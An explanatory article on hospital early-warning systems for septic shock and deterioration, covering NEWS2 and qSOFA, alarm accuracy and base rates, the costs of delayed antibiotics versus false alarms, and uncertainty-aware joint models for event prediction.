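# Uncertainty-aware early warning in hospitals: when to raise an alarm for septic shock and other deterioration

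## Deteriorating patients, septic shock and hospital warning scores

A hospital early-warning system is a scoring chart or software that flags patients at risk of deteriorating in the coming hours. It uses longitudinal data, meaning repeated measurements of the same patient, such as pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood tests. A deterioration event is a defined outcome that marks a patient's decline, such as septic shock, cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death. These events are hard to predict because the signs that precede them also appear in many patients who are about to get better.

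For example, a man is recovering from bowel surgery on an ordinary ward. At ten in the evening his systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 118 mmHg and his pulse is 92. At four in the morning the nurse finds a pressure of 99, a pulse of 98 and 20 breaths a minute. His temperature, oxygen level and alertness are normal. Nobody knows what happened in between. His pressure may have fallen steadily for six hours. The reading may be low because he is fast asleep, because the cuff fits badly, or because an infection in his abdomen is starting to impair his circulation. The nurse can call a doctor now, quite possibly for nothing, or wait for the next readings, by which time he may be much sicker.

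### Sepsis and septic shock

An infection becomes sepsis when the body's response to it injures the body's own organs. In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) turned that idea into criteria that a clinician or a computer can check, using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A patient with suspected infection has sepsis if the SOFA total rises by 2 points or more. In a general hospital population, about 10% of patients who meet these criteria die.

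Septic shock is a more lethal subset of sepsis. Even after adequate fluids, the patient needs vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels) to keep the mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above, and has more than 2 mmol/L of lactate, a marker of cells under stress, in the blood. In an international registry, 42.3% of patients who met both criteria died in hospital, compared with 30.1% of those who needed vasopressors but had normal lactate and 25.7% of those with raised lactate alone.

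These criteria are awkward for anyone building an alarm because the recorded onset depends partly on what staff did and when. A patient meets the definition of septic shock only after a doctor has started vasopressors and someone has ordered a lactate test. Researchers working from old records identify "suspected infection" by looking for orders of antibiotics and cultures. Singer and colleagues state that no gold-standard test for sepsis exists and that cultures come back positive in only 30% to 40% of cases. SOFA depends on laboratory results, so it can lag behind kidney failure when nobody has run a kidney test since the previous day.

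Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international treatment guideline, kept these definitions and added four grades of confidence in the diagnosis: definite, probable, possible and unlikely. According to SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the summary from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, patients with probable sepsis should get antibiotics within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, doctors have up to three hours to investigate first. If infection is unlikely, they can withhold antibiotics and keep monitoring the patient. The panel rated the evidence for these time limits as very low in certainty, but the guideline already gives doctors an official, time-limited option between treating for sepsis and dismissing it.

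In *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) describe a revision of SOFA that counts newer drugs and breathing support and changes several cut-offs. They advise researchers to calculate both the old and new scores for a while, because studies that use Sepsis-3 rely on the old one.

### Points at the bedside: qSOFA and NEWS2

Because SOFA needs blood tests, Singer and colleagues also proposed a quick version, qSOFA, with three criteria: at least 22 breaths a minute, systolic pressure of 100 or less, and altered mental state. An infected patient who meets two of the three is considered likely to have a poor outcome, and the man on the ward meets one.

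When used for screening, qSOFA misses too many people with sepsis. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison across 221,429 ambulance records in which it detected 23.1% of sepsis cases. *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies from poorer countries, found that it detected only 51%. The 2026 guideline recommends four other scores over qSOFA when a hospital screens with a single tool.

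One of the four is NEWS2, the standard score in British hospitals. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives the full scheme. A nurse records breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each earns 0 to 3 points depending on how far it lies from normal, and a patient on supplemental oxygen gets 2 more. For systolic pressure, 111 to 219 scores 0, 101 to 110 scores 1, 91 to 100 scores 2, and 90 or below scores 3. The total then fixes the response, which the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) lays out:

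| NEWS2 total | Minimum checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 points on any one measurement | Hourly | The ward's medical team reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | Hourly | Urgent assessment by clinicians competent in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills |

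At ten in the evening the man scored 1, for his pulse. At four he scores 3: two points for the pressure and one for the pulse. Under the chart's rules the next check can wait until somewhere between eight and ten in the morning. But if the nurse had counted 21 breaths instead of 20, he would have earned another 2 points, reached 5, and had an urgent review and hourly checks. Anyone counting breaths at a bedside can be out by one. The total carries no margin of error, so a shaky 3 looks the same as a solid 3. (The college does tell staff to escalate whenever they are worried, whatever the score, and a good nurse might well do so here.)

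The college acknowledges that its thresholds are a compromise between overwhelming hospitals with alarms and missing chances to intervene early. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis in British emergency departments, 30-day mortality rose with the first score, from 5.5% for scores of 0 to 4 to 11.3% for scores of 5 or 6 and 27.6% for scores of 9 or more. Still, 5.5% is not a low death rate for patients below the alarm threshold.

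### How often anyone looks

The six-hour gap applies to wards. In intensive care, monitors track pulse and oxygen continuously, and a patient in shock may have a line in an artery that measures blood pressure with every heartbeat. Emergency departments fall somewhere between the two. Staff measure new arrivals at triage and again during the stay, but they often make the first decision from a single set of readings, with no earlier ones to show a trend.

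In *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) find that hospitals use software mostly for triage and patient flow in the emergency department and for repeated reassessment from continuous data in intensive care. Prediction in intensive care is still not easy, even with more data. Singer and colleagues found that qSOFA predicted death less well there than on the wards, probably because vasopressors, sedatives and ventilators alter the signs it counts.

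### What a model that reads the record adds

A statistical model connected to the electronic record can use much more than six vital signs. Gao and colleagues list laboratory trends, medication records and nursing notes among the usual inputs. The model derives its weights from data on past patients, whereas the NEWS2 committee used clinical opinion to adjust the score's weights. The model recalculates automatically, so nobody has to add up points. Its output can be an event probability, the estimated chance that the event happens within a stated number of hours, while a NEWS2 total has no direct meaning.

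It cannot supply a reading that nobody took. In *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm*, Valik, Ward and colleagues (2023) built such a model from 82,852 hospital admissions, using data from outside intensive care. The model produced a new prediction each hour only if new data had entered the record. Over a median stay of nearly four days, the median number of measurements ranged from one to six, depending on the variable. The model might have had no new data for the man on the ward between ten and four.

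### The measures of accuracy

Five terms recur whenever anyone evaluates these systems.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the system raises an alarm.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom it stays silent.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true. A false alarm is one for a patient who does not have the event within the stated window.
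- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% probability go on to have the event.

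Lowering the alarm threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because it catches more true cases and triggers more false alarms. Gao and colleagues cite one sepsis model with 98% specificity and 26% sensitivity, and another with 90% sensitivity and 64% specificity. AUC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, which is convenient for comparing models but not much use to a nurse working with one threshold. It also doesn't measure calibration. Halving every probability a model produces leaves the ranking of patients, and so the AUC, unchanged, but makes accurate probabilities badly wrong. That matters a lot when someone has to weigh a probability against the consequences of acting on it.

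### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate, with a system that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Of the 980 who will not deteriorate, 10% set off an alarm anyway, which makes 98. Staff answer 114 alarms and 16 are true, so the PPV is 14%. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who have the event (the base rate),

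$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because 20 true alarms and 98 false ones give a PPV of 17%. Raising specificity to 95% would halve the false alarms and lift the PPV to 25%. The base rate matters more. In a group where 200 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, the original system would have a PPV of 67%.

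A patient's risk of deterioration rises sevenfold after an alarm, from 2% to 14%, and falls to about 0.5% if there is no alarm. The alarm is therefore informative, even though deterioration remains unlikely after it.

Real figures are similar. In the ambulance records that Prescott and colleagues cite, NEWS2 had 73.1% sensitivity, 81.6% specificity and a PPV of 6.5%, which implies that fewer than 2 patients in 100 had sepsis. Valik and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.950 for sepsis within 48 hours, which is conventionally considered excellent, against 0.872 for NEWS2. At a threshold that gave 85% sensitivity and 91% specificity, the model's PPV was 9%, or roughly ten false alarms for each true one. NEWS2 at its usual trigger of 5 had a higher PPV, 14.5%, but a sensitivity of only 42%. In a fairer comparison, with the model's threshold set to match that sensitivity, its PPV was 19.7%, so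 about four in five of its alarms were still false.

The man on the ward belongs to a group in which sepsis is particularly hard to predict. When Valik and colleagues considered only sepsis that began more than four days into a hospital stay, the model kept its 85% sensitivity and most of its specificity (88.5%), but its PPV dropped to 1.3%, because late-onset sepsis is rare and each extra day in hospital adds predictions that can be wrong.

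### Three reasons to be unsure

A PPV describes a population of alarms. For an individual patient, an event probability may mislead for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

One reason a predicted probability may be uncertain is that the measurements are too few or too old. A probability of 10% based on hourly readings and a fresh lactate result is more trustworthy than the same 10% based on a single reading taken six hours ago. An uncertainty interval shows this difference by giving the range in which the event probability plausibly lies, given how much staff have measured. It might be perhaps 8% to 12% for the first patient and 2% to 35% for the second. More measurements from the same patient narrow the interval, and a repeat blood pressure reading takes a couple of minutes.

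A model's prediction may also be uncertain because the patient is unlike those it learned from. Even the paper NEWS2 chart has this problem. The Royal College of Physicians rules it out for children under 16 and for pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to acute illness. It also urges caution after spinal cord injury, which can itself disturb pulse, temperature and blood pressure. Taking more readings from such a patient helps little, because the doubt is about what the readings mean. Data from other, similar patients can help, but somebody has to collect it and rebuild the model before the next such patient arrives.

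The last source of uncertainty is chance in the course of the illness. Two patients can have the same infection and identical records at four in the morning, yet by noon one may be improving while the other is in shock. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty that more data can reduce epistemic. The boundary between the two can shift, because a new blood test may reveal a difference between patients that previously looked like chance. But with the tests a hospital has on a given night, some uncertainty will remain however often the nurse checks the patient.

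The value of waiting depends on why the system is unsure. If it is unsure because the reading of 99 followed a six-hour gap, another reading in fifteen minutes could resolve much of the uncertainty. If the man has a spinal cord injury, the new reading will be as hard to interpret as the last one. If his measurements are recent and his case is ordinary but the system is still unsure, only seeing how the illness develops will provide more information.

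## What late detection and false alarms cost

The right alarm threshold for a hospital depends on how much harm a late alarm does compared with a false one. Researchers know more about the harm from delay, mostly from studies of antibiotics, because hospital records show when a patient got the first dose and whether the patient survived. A sepsis alarm helps mainly by bringing treatment forward, so these studies are the best guide to how much an hour of warning benefits patients.

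### Delay in septic shock

Clinicians often say that each hour without antibiotics lowers survival by about 8%. The figure comes from *Duration of hypotension before initiation of effective antimicrobial therapy* (Kumar et al., 2006), which reviewed the records of 2,731 adults with septic shock in Canada and the United States between 1989 and 2004. The study measured delay from the time when blood pressure fell and fluids failed to restore it for long. Of the patients who first received an effective antibiotic within an hour of that point, 79.9% survived. Over the next six hours, survival fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points for each hour of delay.

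These patients were already in shock, 56.2% of them died, and half waited about six hours or more for an effective drug. The Bottom Line, a critical-care review site, points out that 38% needed surgery or drainage to remove the source of infection, and that the paper doesn't report whether or when they had it. The steep fall also applies only to the first hours. Across all delays, some longer than twelve hours, the odds of death rose by an average of 12% an hour, which would raise a 50% risk of dying to about 53% after one hour.

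Later studies looked at emergency departments, where doctors now start treatment much sooner. Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues (2017), in *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis*, sampled 35,000 patients who received antibiotics within six hours of arriving at one of 21 Californian hospitals. In septic shock, each hour of delay was associated with 14% higher odds of death, or 1.8 more deaths per 100 patients. This effect is large, but less than a quarter of the famous earlier estimate.

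*Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality* (Pak, Young and colleagues, 2023) covers 104,248 adults with suspected infection, including 25,990 with suspected septic shock. Among patients in shock who got antibiotics within six hours, the odds of death rose by 7% for each hour of delay. In a model that treated each hour separately, every hour of delay was still associated with higher mortality.

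### Delay in sepsis without shock

The effect is much smaller, and may be absent for short delays, in patients who are not in shock. Among patients with "severe sepsis", an older category close to what doctors now call sepsis, Liu and colleagues found 0.4 more deaths per 100 patients for each hour of delay. Pak and colleagues estimated a 3% rise in the odds of death per hour, but their data were compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 9% rise. Only delays of more than six hours were clearly associated with higher mortality.

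*Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) used reports on the largest of the well-known cohorts, 49,331 patients from 149 hospitals in New York, where the state requires sepsis protocols. Just under half the patients had septic shock, and the rest had sepsis without shock. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death, and the association appeared stronger in patients on vasopressors. Mortality was about 3 percentage points higher when staff finished the initial tests and antibiotics at six hours rather than within the first hour.

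An early-warning alarm can shorten the wait for antibiotics only before they are ordered. *The association between antibiotic delay intervals and hospital mortality among patients* (2021) reports a median of 2.7 hours from triage to the antibiotic order and 0.6 hours from order to infusion, so most of the delay comes before the order. But mortality was not significantly higher than with no delay until the time from triage to order exceeded six hours.

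EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk*, however, reports an analysis by Philippon and colleagues (2025) in which patients without low blood pressure had twice the odds of death if they got antibiotics after the first hour. The confidence interval ran from 1.08 to 3.76, so the true effect could be slight or large. The data came from a randomized trial, but the timing of treatment wasn't randomized, so the comparison could be biased.

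### Why sicker patients confuse the comparison

In all these cohorts, doctors decided whom to treat first. They tend to start with patients who look very ill, and those patients die more often however quickly they get antibiotics, which hides the benefit of early treatment. Liu and colleagues found the highest crude mortality, 11.4%, among patients treated in the first hour, against 9.5% in the second. The Hospitalist's *Does the time to first antibiotics affect the risk of progression* reports that, among more than 74,000 patients with suspected sepsis in Kansas, those who looked sicker on arrival went into shock more often despite getting antibiotics earlier.

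The bias can also exaggerate the harm of delay. Patients with vague symptoms may wait longer because nobody is sure what is wrong, and a crowded department that is slow with antibiotics may be slow with other care too. In the cohort of 15,317 patients in *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, 35.9% of those treated within an hour died, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. After adjustment for severity and other differences, the death rate with early treatment was only about 6% lower in relative terms, so most of the crude gap apparently came from differences between the patients.

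The usual reply is that researchers can measure severity and adjust for it. Liu and colleagues used vital signs from the first hour to reconstruct what doctors saw when they decided whom to treat. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain their result only if it were at least twice as common in patients treated an hour later and raised the odds of death by more than 35%. Many patient characteristics raise the odds of death that much, but it seems unlikely that one would be twice as common in patients treated just an hour later.

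That reply only partly resolves the question. When Pak and colleagues varied the adjustments, the maximum delay allowed and the grouping by severity, the association changed in size, significance and even direction. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, a study of 2,215 patients, found no effect per hour of delay after adjustment. It also found no clear effect in septic shock, though only 179 patients met the current definition.

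Trials haven't resolved whether giving antibiotics earlier saves lives. In one of two trials cited by Prescott and colleagues, emergency departments gave antibiotics 73 minutes sooner, and the estimated effect on mortality ranged from a halving to a 39% increase. In the other, ambulance crews gave antibiotics 96 minutes sooner and mortality barely changed, but only 8% of the comparison group died. If each hour of delay adds 0.4 deaths per 100 patients, treating 96 minutes sooner would save about 0.6 lives per 100, which is too small to distinguish from zero in that trial.

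The evidence that delay harms patients with septic shock is good enough to act on. For patients without shock, a delay of an hour or two probably does little harm on average, but one of more than six hours probably increases deaths.

The 2026 guideline makes much the same distinction. For a patient in shock, Prescott and colleagues recommend antibiotics within an hour even if sepsis is only a possible explanation, without allowing three hours to investigate first. In effect, the panel accepts more unnecessary treatment where delay is more dangerous. It left this advice unchanged from 2021 and doubted that anyone could run the large trials needed to improve the evidence.

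### What a false alarm costs

The most obvious harm from false alarms is lost time. The hospital in the earlier example had 98 false alarms for every 16 true ones. If checking a patient takes half an hour, those 98 use up 49 hours of clinical work that could have gone to other patients, some of whom are also ill. Liu and colleagues raise the same worry about antibiotic targets, which can divert attention from other urgent needs in a busy emergency department.

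Some false alarms also lead to treatment. Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10% to 30% of patients initially treated for sepsis turn out to have no bacterial infection. These patients face the risks of antibiotics without the benefit. The drugs can cause direct side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. They also kill harmless gut bacteria, which can let *Clostridioides difficile* multiply and cause severe, sometimes fatal, diarrhea. Hallie Prescott, the guideline's first author, says in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship* that "we haven't really thought about the off-target effects of antibiotics before."

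After a false alarm, a doctor can still examine the patient and decide against antibiotics. The expected harm of a false alarm is the chance that it ends in treatment, multiplied by the harm of that treatment, so it depends heavily on what the hospital tells staff to do when an alarm goes off. A false alarm that sends someone to check on the patient does much less expected harm than one that starts an antibiotic order.

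### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in staff response to alarms when many are false. It causes staff to miss patients who are deteriorating. In the example hospital, all 16 patients with true alarms benefit if staff respond promptly to every alarm, but only 8 benefit if staff have come to expect false alarms and respond promptly to half.

Suppose the hospital now raises the threshold, so that sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% and specificity rises from 90% to 97%. The system flags only 12 of the 20 patients who deteriorate, but false alarms fall from 98 to 29. If staff now respond promptly to 80% of alarms, about 10 patients get help in time. The system detects fewer patients and helps more of them. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own, but they show why sensitivity alone is a poor guide to benefit. (Staff can also trust a system too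 much, and relax about a patient because no alarm has sounded.)

### The cost ratio and the break-even probability

To choose a threshold, a hospital needs both costs in the same units. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed event cost *R*, the cost ratio. If the event probability is *p*, raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because that is the chance it is false. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pR*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when *pR* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when

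$$p > \frac{1}{1 + R}$$

An alarm can be the right decision even when it is probably false. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is justified once the probability of deterioration exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. That threshold would be 50% if the two errors were equally bad, and about 2% if a miss were 50 times as bad.

Suppose the man recovering from bowel surgery has an event probability of 6%, and a missed event is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Silence then has an expected loss of 0.6 and an alarm 0.94, so the system should stay silent. But if his uncertainty interval runs from 2% to 35%, it includes the break-even point, and it may be better to wait for another reading before deciding.

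The formula can also show how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify a model's alarms. The sepsis model that Valik and colleagues built had a PPV of 9% at its main threshold, so its average alarm was worth raising only if a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. For sepsis that began after more than four days in hospital, the PPV was 1.3%, which requires a ratio of about 76. Alarms just above the threshold need a higher ratio still, because the PPV averages them with alarms for patients at higher predicted risk.

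### Where a ratio could come from

Ten is a convenient example rather than a measured value, but the evidence on delay allows a rough calculation. The harm from a miss includes only what an alarm could have prevented, so even a correct alarm is worth very little if the patient's nurse has already called the doctor.

Suppose that each true alarm brings antibiotics forward by three hours, and that the associations above are causal. For the example hospital's system, the figures are:

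| Evidence used | Deaths prevented per 100 true alarms | False alarms per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, shock | 23 | 27 |
| Liu and colleagues, shock | 5.4 | 113 |
| Liu and colleagues, severe sepsis | 1.2 | 510 |

Estimates of the harm from delay differ almost twentyfold between studies. Anyone who applies the 8% figure to every patient with suspected sepsis will accept far too many false alarms.

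Still, 113 false alarms at half an hour each take about 57 hours of work, which most people would think worth doing to save a life. If staff time were the only concern, a ratio of ten would be much too low for patients in shock, because it would value a life at about 93 hours of work. The ratio comes down because those hours are taken from other patients' care, some false alarms lead to harmful treatment, and frequent alarms cause alert fatigue. Three hours is also an optimistic assumption, since good staff notice many of these patients without help.

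### Who sets the ratio, and why wards differ

Whoever chooses the threshold also chooses the ratio, often without writing it down. This may be a software company that ships a default setting, a hospital committee that adjusts it, or a national body like the Royal College of Physicians, which set the trigger points for NEWS2. Governments can also influence the ratio, because a rule that counts late antibiotics but not needless ones pushes hospitals towards more alarms. Liu and colleagues recall that earlier requirements to report antibiotic timing in pneumonia drew objections, including that they led to overuse, and that the authorities withdrew them.

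The same ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm won't suit every ward in a hospital. In intensive care, a miss does less harm because a nurse is usually close by and will probably notice the deterioration within minutes. On an ordinary ward at night, it may go unnoticed until the next scheduled check, six hours later. But a false alarm also does more harm there, because one doctor may be covering several wards. The ratio rises or falls depending on which harm increases more, and each ward has to work that out for itself. A cancer ward whose patients have weakened immune systems has a good reason to set the ratio high.

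### Both costs change with time

The formula treats a miss as a single event with a fixed cost. In practice, a system that raises no alarm at four in the morning can still raise one at five, and the harm is then that of an hour's delay. By Liu and colleagues' estimate, waiting fifteen minutes for a repeat reading would cause about 0.45 additional deaths per 100 patients who really were in shock, and 0.1 per 100 with severe sepsis. For someone with only a 6% chance of deteriorating, the expected harm is a small fraction of that. Repeated waits are more dangerous because the delays add up, and in the cohort of 15,317 the risk rose more noticeably after about three hours. In *Scalable Joint Models for Reliable Uncertainty-Aware Event Prediction*, Soleimani, Hensman and Saria (2017) therefore give delay its own cost, separate from the cost of a wrong assessment, in their system for predicting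 septic shock.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how many came before it. When staff have had few, one more mainly takes half an hour of their time. After many, each new one may also make staff slower to answer later true alarms. Suppose it lowers the chance of a prompt response by 0.2 percentage points for each of the 16 true alarms still to come. That adds 0.032 missed patients. If a missed patient counts as 10 units of harm and the lost half hour as 1, the false alarm's total harm rises from 1 to 1.32. A missed patient is then 7.6 times as harmful as a false alarm, down from 10, and the break-even probability rises from 9% to about 12%. An event probability of 10% would therefore justify an alarm on a ward where staff still trust the system, but not where they have begun to ignore it.

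## From irregular measurements to an event probability with an uncertainty interval

The interval of 2% to 35% for the man on the ward was only an illustration. To calculate a real one, a model has to estimate how far his blood pressure could have drifted since the last reading, and how much that drift would change his risk. Older systems left out the first step. They filled each gap in the record with a single value and treated it as a real measurement when calculating the risk.

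### TREWScore and the single guess

A well-known example is TREWScore, which Henry, Hager and colleagues (2015), in *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock*, built from the intensive-care records of 16,234 patients at a Boston hospital. About 14% of them developed septic shock, by an older definition than Sepsis-3. TREWScore estimates a hazard, the rate at which an event strikes patients who have not yet had it. A hazard of 0.02 per hour means roughly a 2% chance of shock in the next hour. The formula is

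$$\lambda(t \mid X) = \lambda_0(t)\, \exp(\beta^T X)$$

where *X* holds the patient's current features, such as pulse and kidney function, β holds their weights, and λ₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone. Each feature multiplies the hazard by some factor. The fitting procedure started with 54 candidate features and kept about half.

On a held-out test set of 3,011 patients, TREWScore had an AUC of 0.83. At a threshold that gave 85% sensitivity and 67% specificity, it flagged patients a median of 28 hours before shock. The patient counts imply a PPV of about 31%, which is this high largely because the base rate was 15%.

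As Soleimani and colleagues describe it, TREWScore first fills in missing values, then calculates the features and the risk from the completed record. The usual ways to fill a gap are to repeat the last reading, insert an average, or predict the missing value from the patient's other data.

Suppose such a system fills gaps by repeating the last reading. At 3:30 a.m., it uses a systolic pressure of 118 for the man on the ward, measured five and a half hours earlier. If a nurse has just measured 118 for the patient in the next bed, and the two patients are otherwise alike, the system gives them the same risk. But the neighbor's pressure is about 118, while the man's could now be 125 or 95. Once the gap is filled, the record doesn't show which reading is old, so no later calculation can account for the difference. False alarms and missed events therefore become more likely where measurements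 are sparse.

Multiple imputation is a partial remedy for gaps in the data. Statisticians fill each gap many times with different plausible values, run the analysis on every completed copy, and look at how much the results vary. Soleimani and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical when each patient has many signals and many irregular readings.

### Curves instead of filled gaps

Their own alternative is a joint model, which fits the measurements and the times of septic shock together, so that uncertainty about the first carries through to the second. It follows ten signals: pulse, systolic pressure, breathing rate, urine output, a coma score, white cell count, two blood markers of kidney function, and the acidity and oxygen of arterial blood. The measured value of signal *d* at time *t* is

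$$y_d(t) = \underbrace{w_{d1}\, g_1(t) + w_{d2}\, g_2(t)}_{\text{shared curves}} + \underbrace{\kappa_d\, v_d(t)}_{\text{the signal's own curve}} + \underbrace{\epsilon_d(t)}_{\text{error}}$$

Each *g* and *v* is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Before anyone measures the patient, a wide range of curves is plausible. Each reading makes the curves that pass far from it less likely, so the range narrows near the reading and widens again further away. A function called the kernel sets how fast it widens. Here the correlation between a curve's values at two times is

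$$k = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{time between them}}{2 \times \text{length-scale}}\right)$$

After an error-free reading, the share of the curve's variance that remains is 1 − *k*². With a length-scale of 100 minutes, that share is 14% after fifteen minutes, 45% after one hour and 97% after six hours, so the man's ten o'clock reading is almost no help in estimating the curve at four.

But the model also has slow curves. Soleimani and colleagues start one shared curve at a length-scale of about 100 minutes and the other at between 131 and 635 minutes, depending on whether the patient's record covers one day or five. Training then adjusts both length-scales. At 635 minutes, only 43% of the variance has returned six hours after a reading. An old reading can therefore still help to estimate a patient's general level long after it has stopped helping to estimate what happened in the last hour.

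The error term follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. A reading five units of scale from the true value should occur about once in 65 readings under this distribution, but less than once in a million under the normal. A badly fitting cuff can produce a wildly wrong blood pressure reading, and a model with normal errors would have to bend the whole curve to pass near it. Heavier tails allow the curve to stay close to the other readings.

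The two shared curves help to estimate rarely measured signals from frequently measured ones. In the median patient, the shared curves had twice the weight of the signal's own curve for pulse, 119 times for arterial oxygen and 281 times for white cell count. Between blood tests, the estimated white cell count therefore depends almost entirely on changes in the other signals. This is reasonable if the signals usually deteriorate together, but risky for a patient whose white cell count doesn't follow the other signals.

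### From curves to a probability

The model next condenses the curves into one number. For each signal it takes an average over the patient's stay, giving more weight to recent hours, and then adds up the signals using learned weights α:

$$\bar f(t) = \sum_d \alpha_d \int_0^t \rho_c(t';t)\, f_d(t')\, dt', \qquad \rho_c(t';t) = \frac{c\, e^{-c(t-t')}}{1 - e^{-ct}}$$

Here *f* is the signal without its measurement error, and *c* controls how quickly the past loses weight. If *c* were 0.1 per hour, the weight would halve about every seven hours. The result enters a hazard for each future time *s*:

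$$\lambda(s;t) = \exp\left(b + a(s-t) + \gamma^T x_t + \bar f(t)\right)$$

The term *x* holds facts that the model treats as certain, such as diabetes, chronic heart failure and the time since the first antibiotics, and *a* lets the risk rise or fall as the hours pass. The probability of septic shock within the next Δ hours is then

$$H = 1 - \exp\left(-\lambda(t;t)\, \frac{e^{a\Delta} - 1}{a}\right)$$

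When *a* is close to zero, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−λΔ).

A weighted average of a Gaussian process over time follows a normal distribution, and so does a sum of such averages. The logarithm of the hazard is therefore normally distributed, and the software can calculate its mean and standard deviation exactly from the fitted curves. Since *H* always rises with the hazard, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the log-hazard convert directly into the same percentiles of *H*, which are the ends of a 90% uncertainty interval.

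For a patient with a median hazard of 0.02 per hour, constant over the next 12 hours, the median of *H* is 1 − exp(−0.24), or 0.21. The interval runs from 0.14 to 0.33 if staff have measured him often and the standard deviation of the log-hazard is 0.3, and from 0.05 to 0.71 if they have measured him rarely and the standard deviation is 1.0.

With a missed event ten times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability was 9%. The first interval lies entirely above 9%, while the second extends below it. Soleimani and colleagues use the ends of the interval to decide whether to alarm or wait, whereas most systems keep only a single number.

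Even as a single figure, 0.21 is too low for the second patient. The possible high hazards add more risk than the possible low ones remove, so the average of *H* over the whole distribution is 0.27. A system that calculates the risk from one best guess of each signal would underestimate it by six percentage points.

The interval doesn't account for randomness in how the illness develops. A patient whose *H* is 0.21 with hardly any spread still has about a one in five chance of going into shock.

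Soleimani and colleagues illustrate the model with two patients. Patient A went into septic shock on his fifth day. From the first three and a half days of data, the model estimated a very high probability of shock within 36 hours, with a narrow interval, and the shock came 36 hours later. The largest contributions to his log-hazard were a low coma score (0.27), low arterial oxygen (0.19) and a fast pulse (0.13), which together multiplied his hazard by about 1.8. Patient B never had shock, and his estimated probability stayed fairly low. One of his breathing-rate measurements was far from the rest, but the fitted curve barely moved towards it. The researchers chose these two patients as examples, so the cases show how the model works but are very weak evidence of how often it is right.

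The interval is also narrower than it should be, because Soleimani and colleagues calculate a distribution for the curves but use single best estimates for the weights α, the weights *w* of the shared curves and every other parameter. Those estimates would be somewhat different with another sample of patients, and the interval leaves that variation out. It can also be misleadingly narrow for a patient who is unlike anyone in the training data, if staff have measured him often. Conformal prediction addresses this problem.

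### Patients whose treatment hides the outcome

Suppose a doctor gives the man on the ward half a liter of fluid at five in the morning and he never goes into shock. He may have been in no danger, or the fluid may have prevented the shock. If the fluid prevented it, a warning system should learn to treat readings like his at four as a warning. But if his record is labeled "no shock" in the training data, the model will be trained to treat them as safe. Since doctors mostly treat patients who look ill, this would happen often for the patients who matter most.

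Henry and colleagues treat such outcomes as censored, meaning that the data reveal only part of the answer. If *S*(*t*) is the probability of remaining free of shock until time *t*, training rewards the model for giving a high value to whatever the record does establish:

| What happened | What the record establishes | Term in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Shock without earlier treatment | Shock began at *T* | λ(*T*) × *S*(*T*) |
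| Treatment at *T*, no shock | No shock before *T* | *S*(*T*) |
| Treatment at *T*₁, shock at *T*₂ | Untreated, shock would have begun between *T*₁ and *T*₂ | *S*(*T*₁) − *S*(*T*₂) |

TREWScore handles the last kind of patient by making 100 copies of the training data, each with a different plausible time of shock. The researchers fitted a model to each copy and averaged the 100 predicted risks. This is multiple imputation of event times rather than measurements, so it does not account for a six-hour gap in blood pressure readings. Averaging also discards the spread between the models' predictions.

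These cases are common. Soleimani and colleagues trained the joint model on 2,363 patients. Of these, 287 had septic shock, and 166 of those 287 were treated before it began. Another 113 patients were treated and never went into shock.

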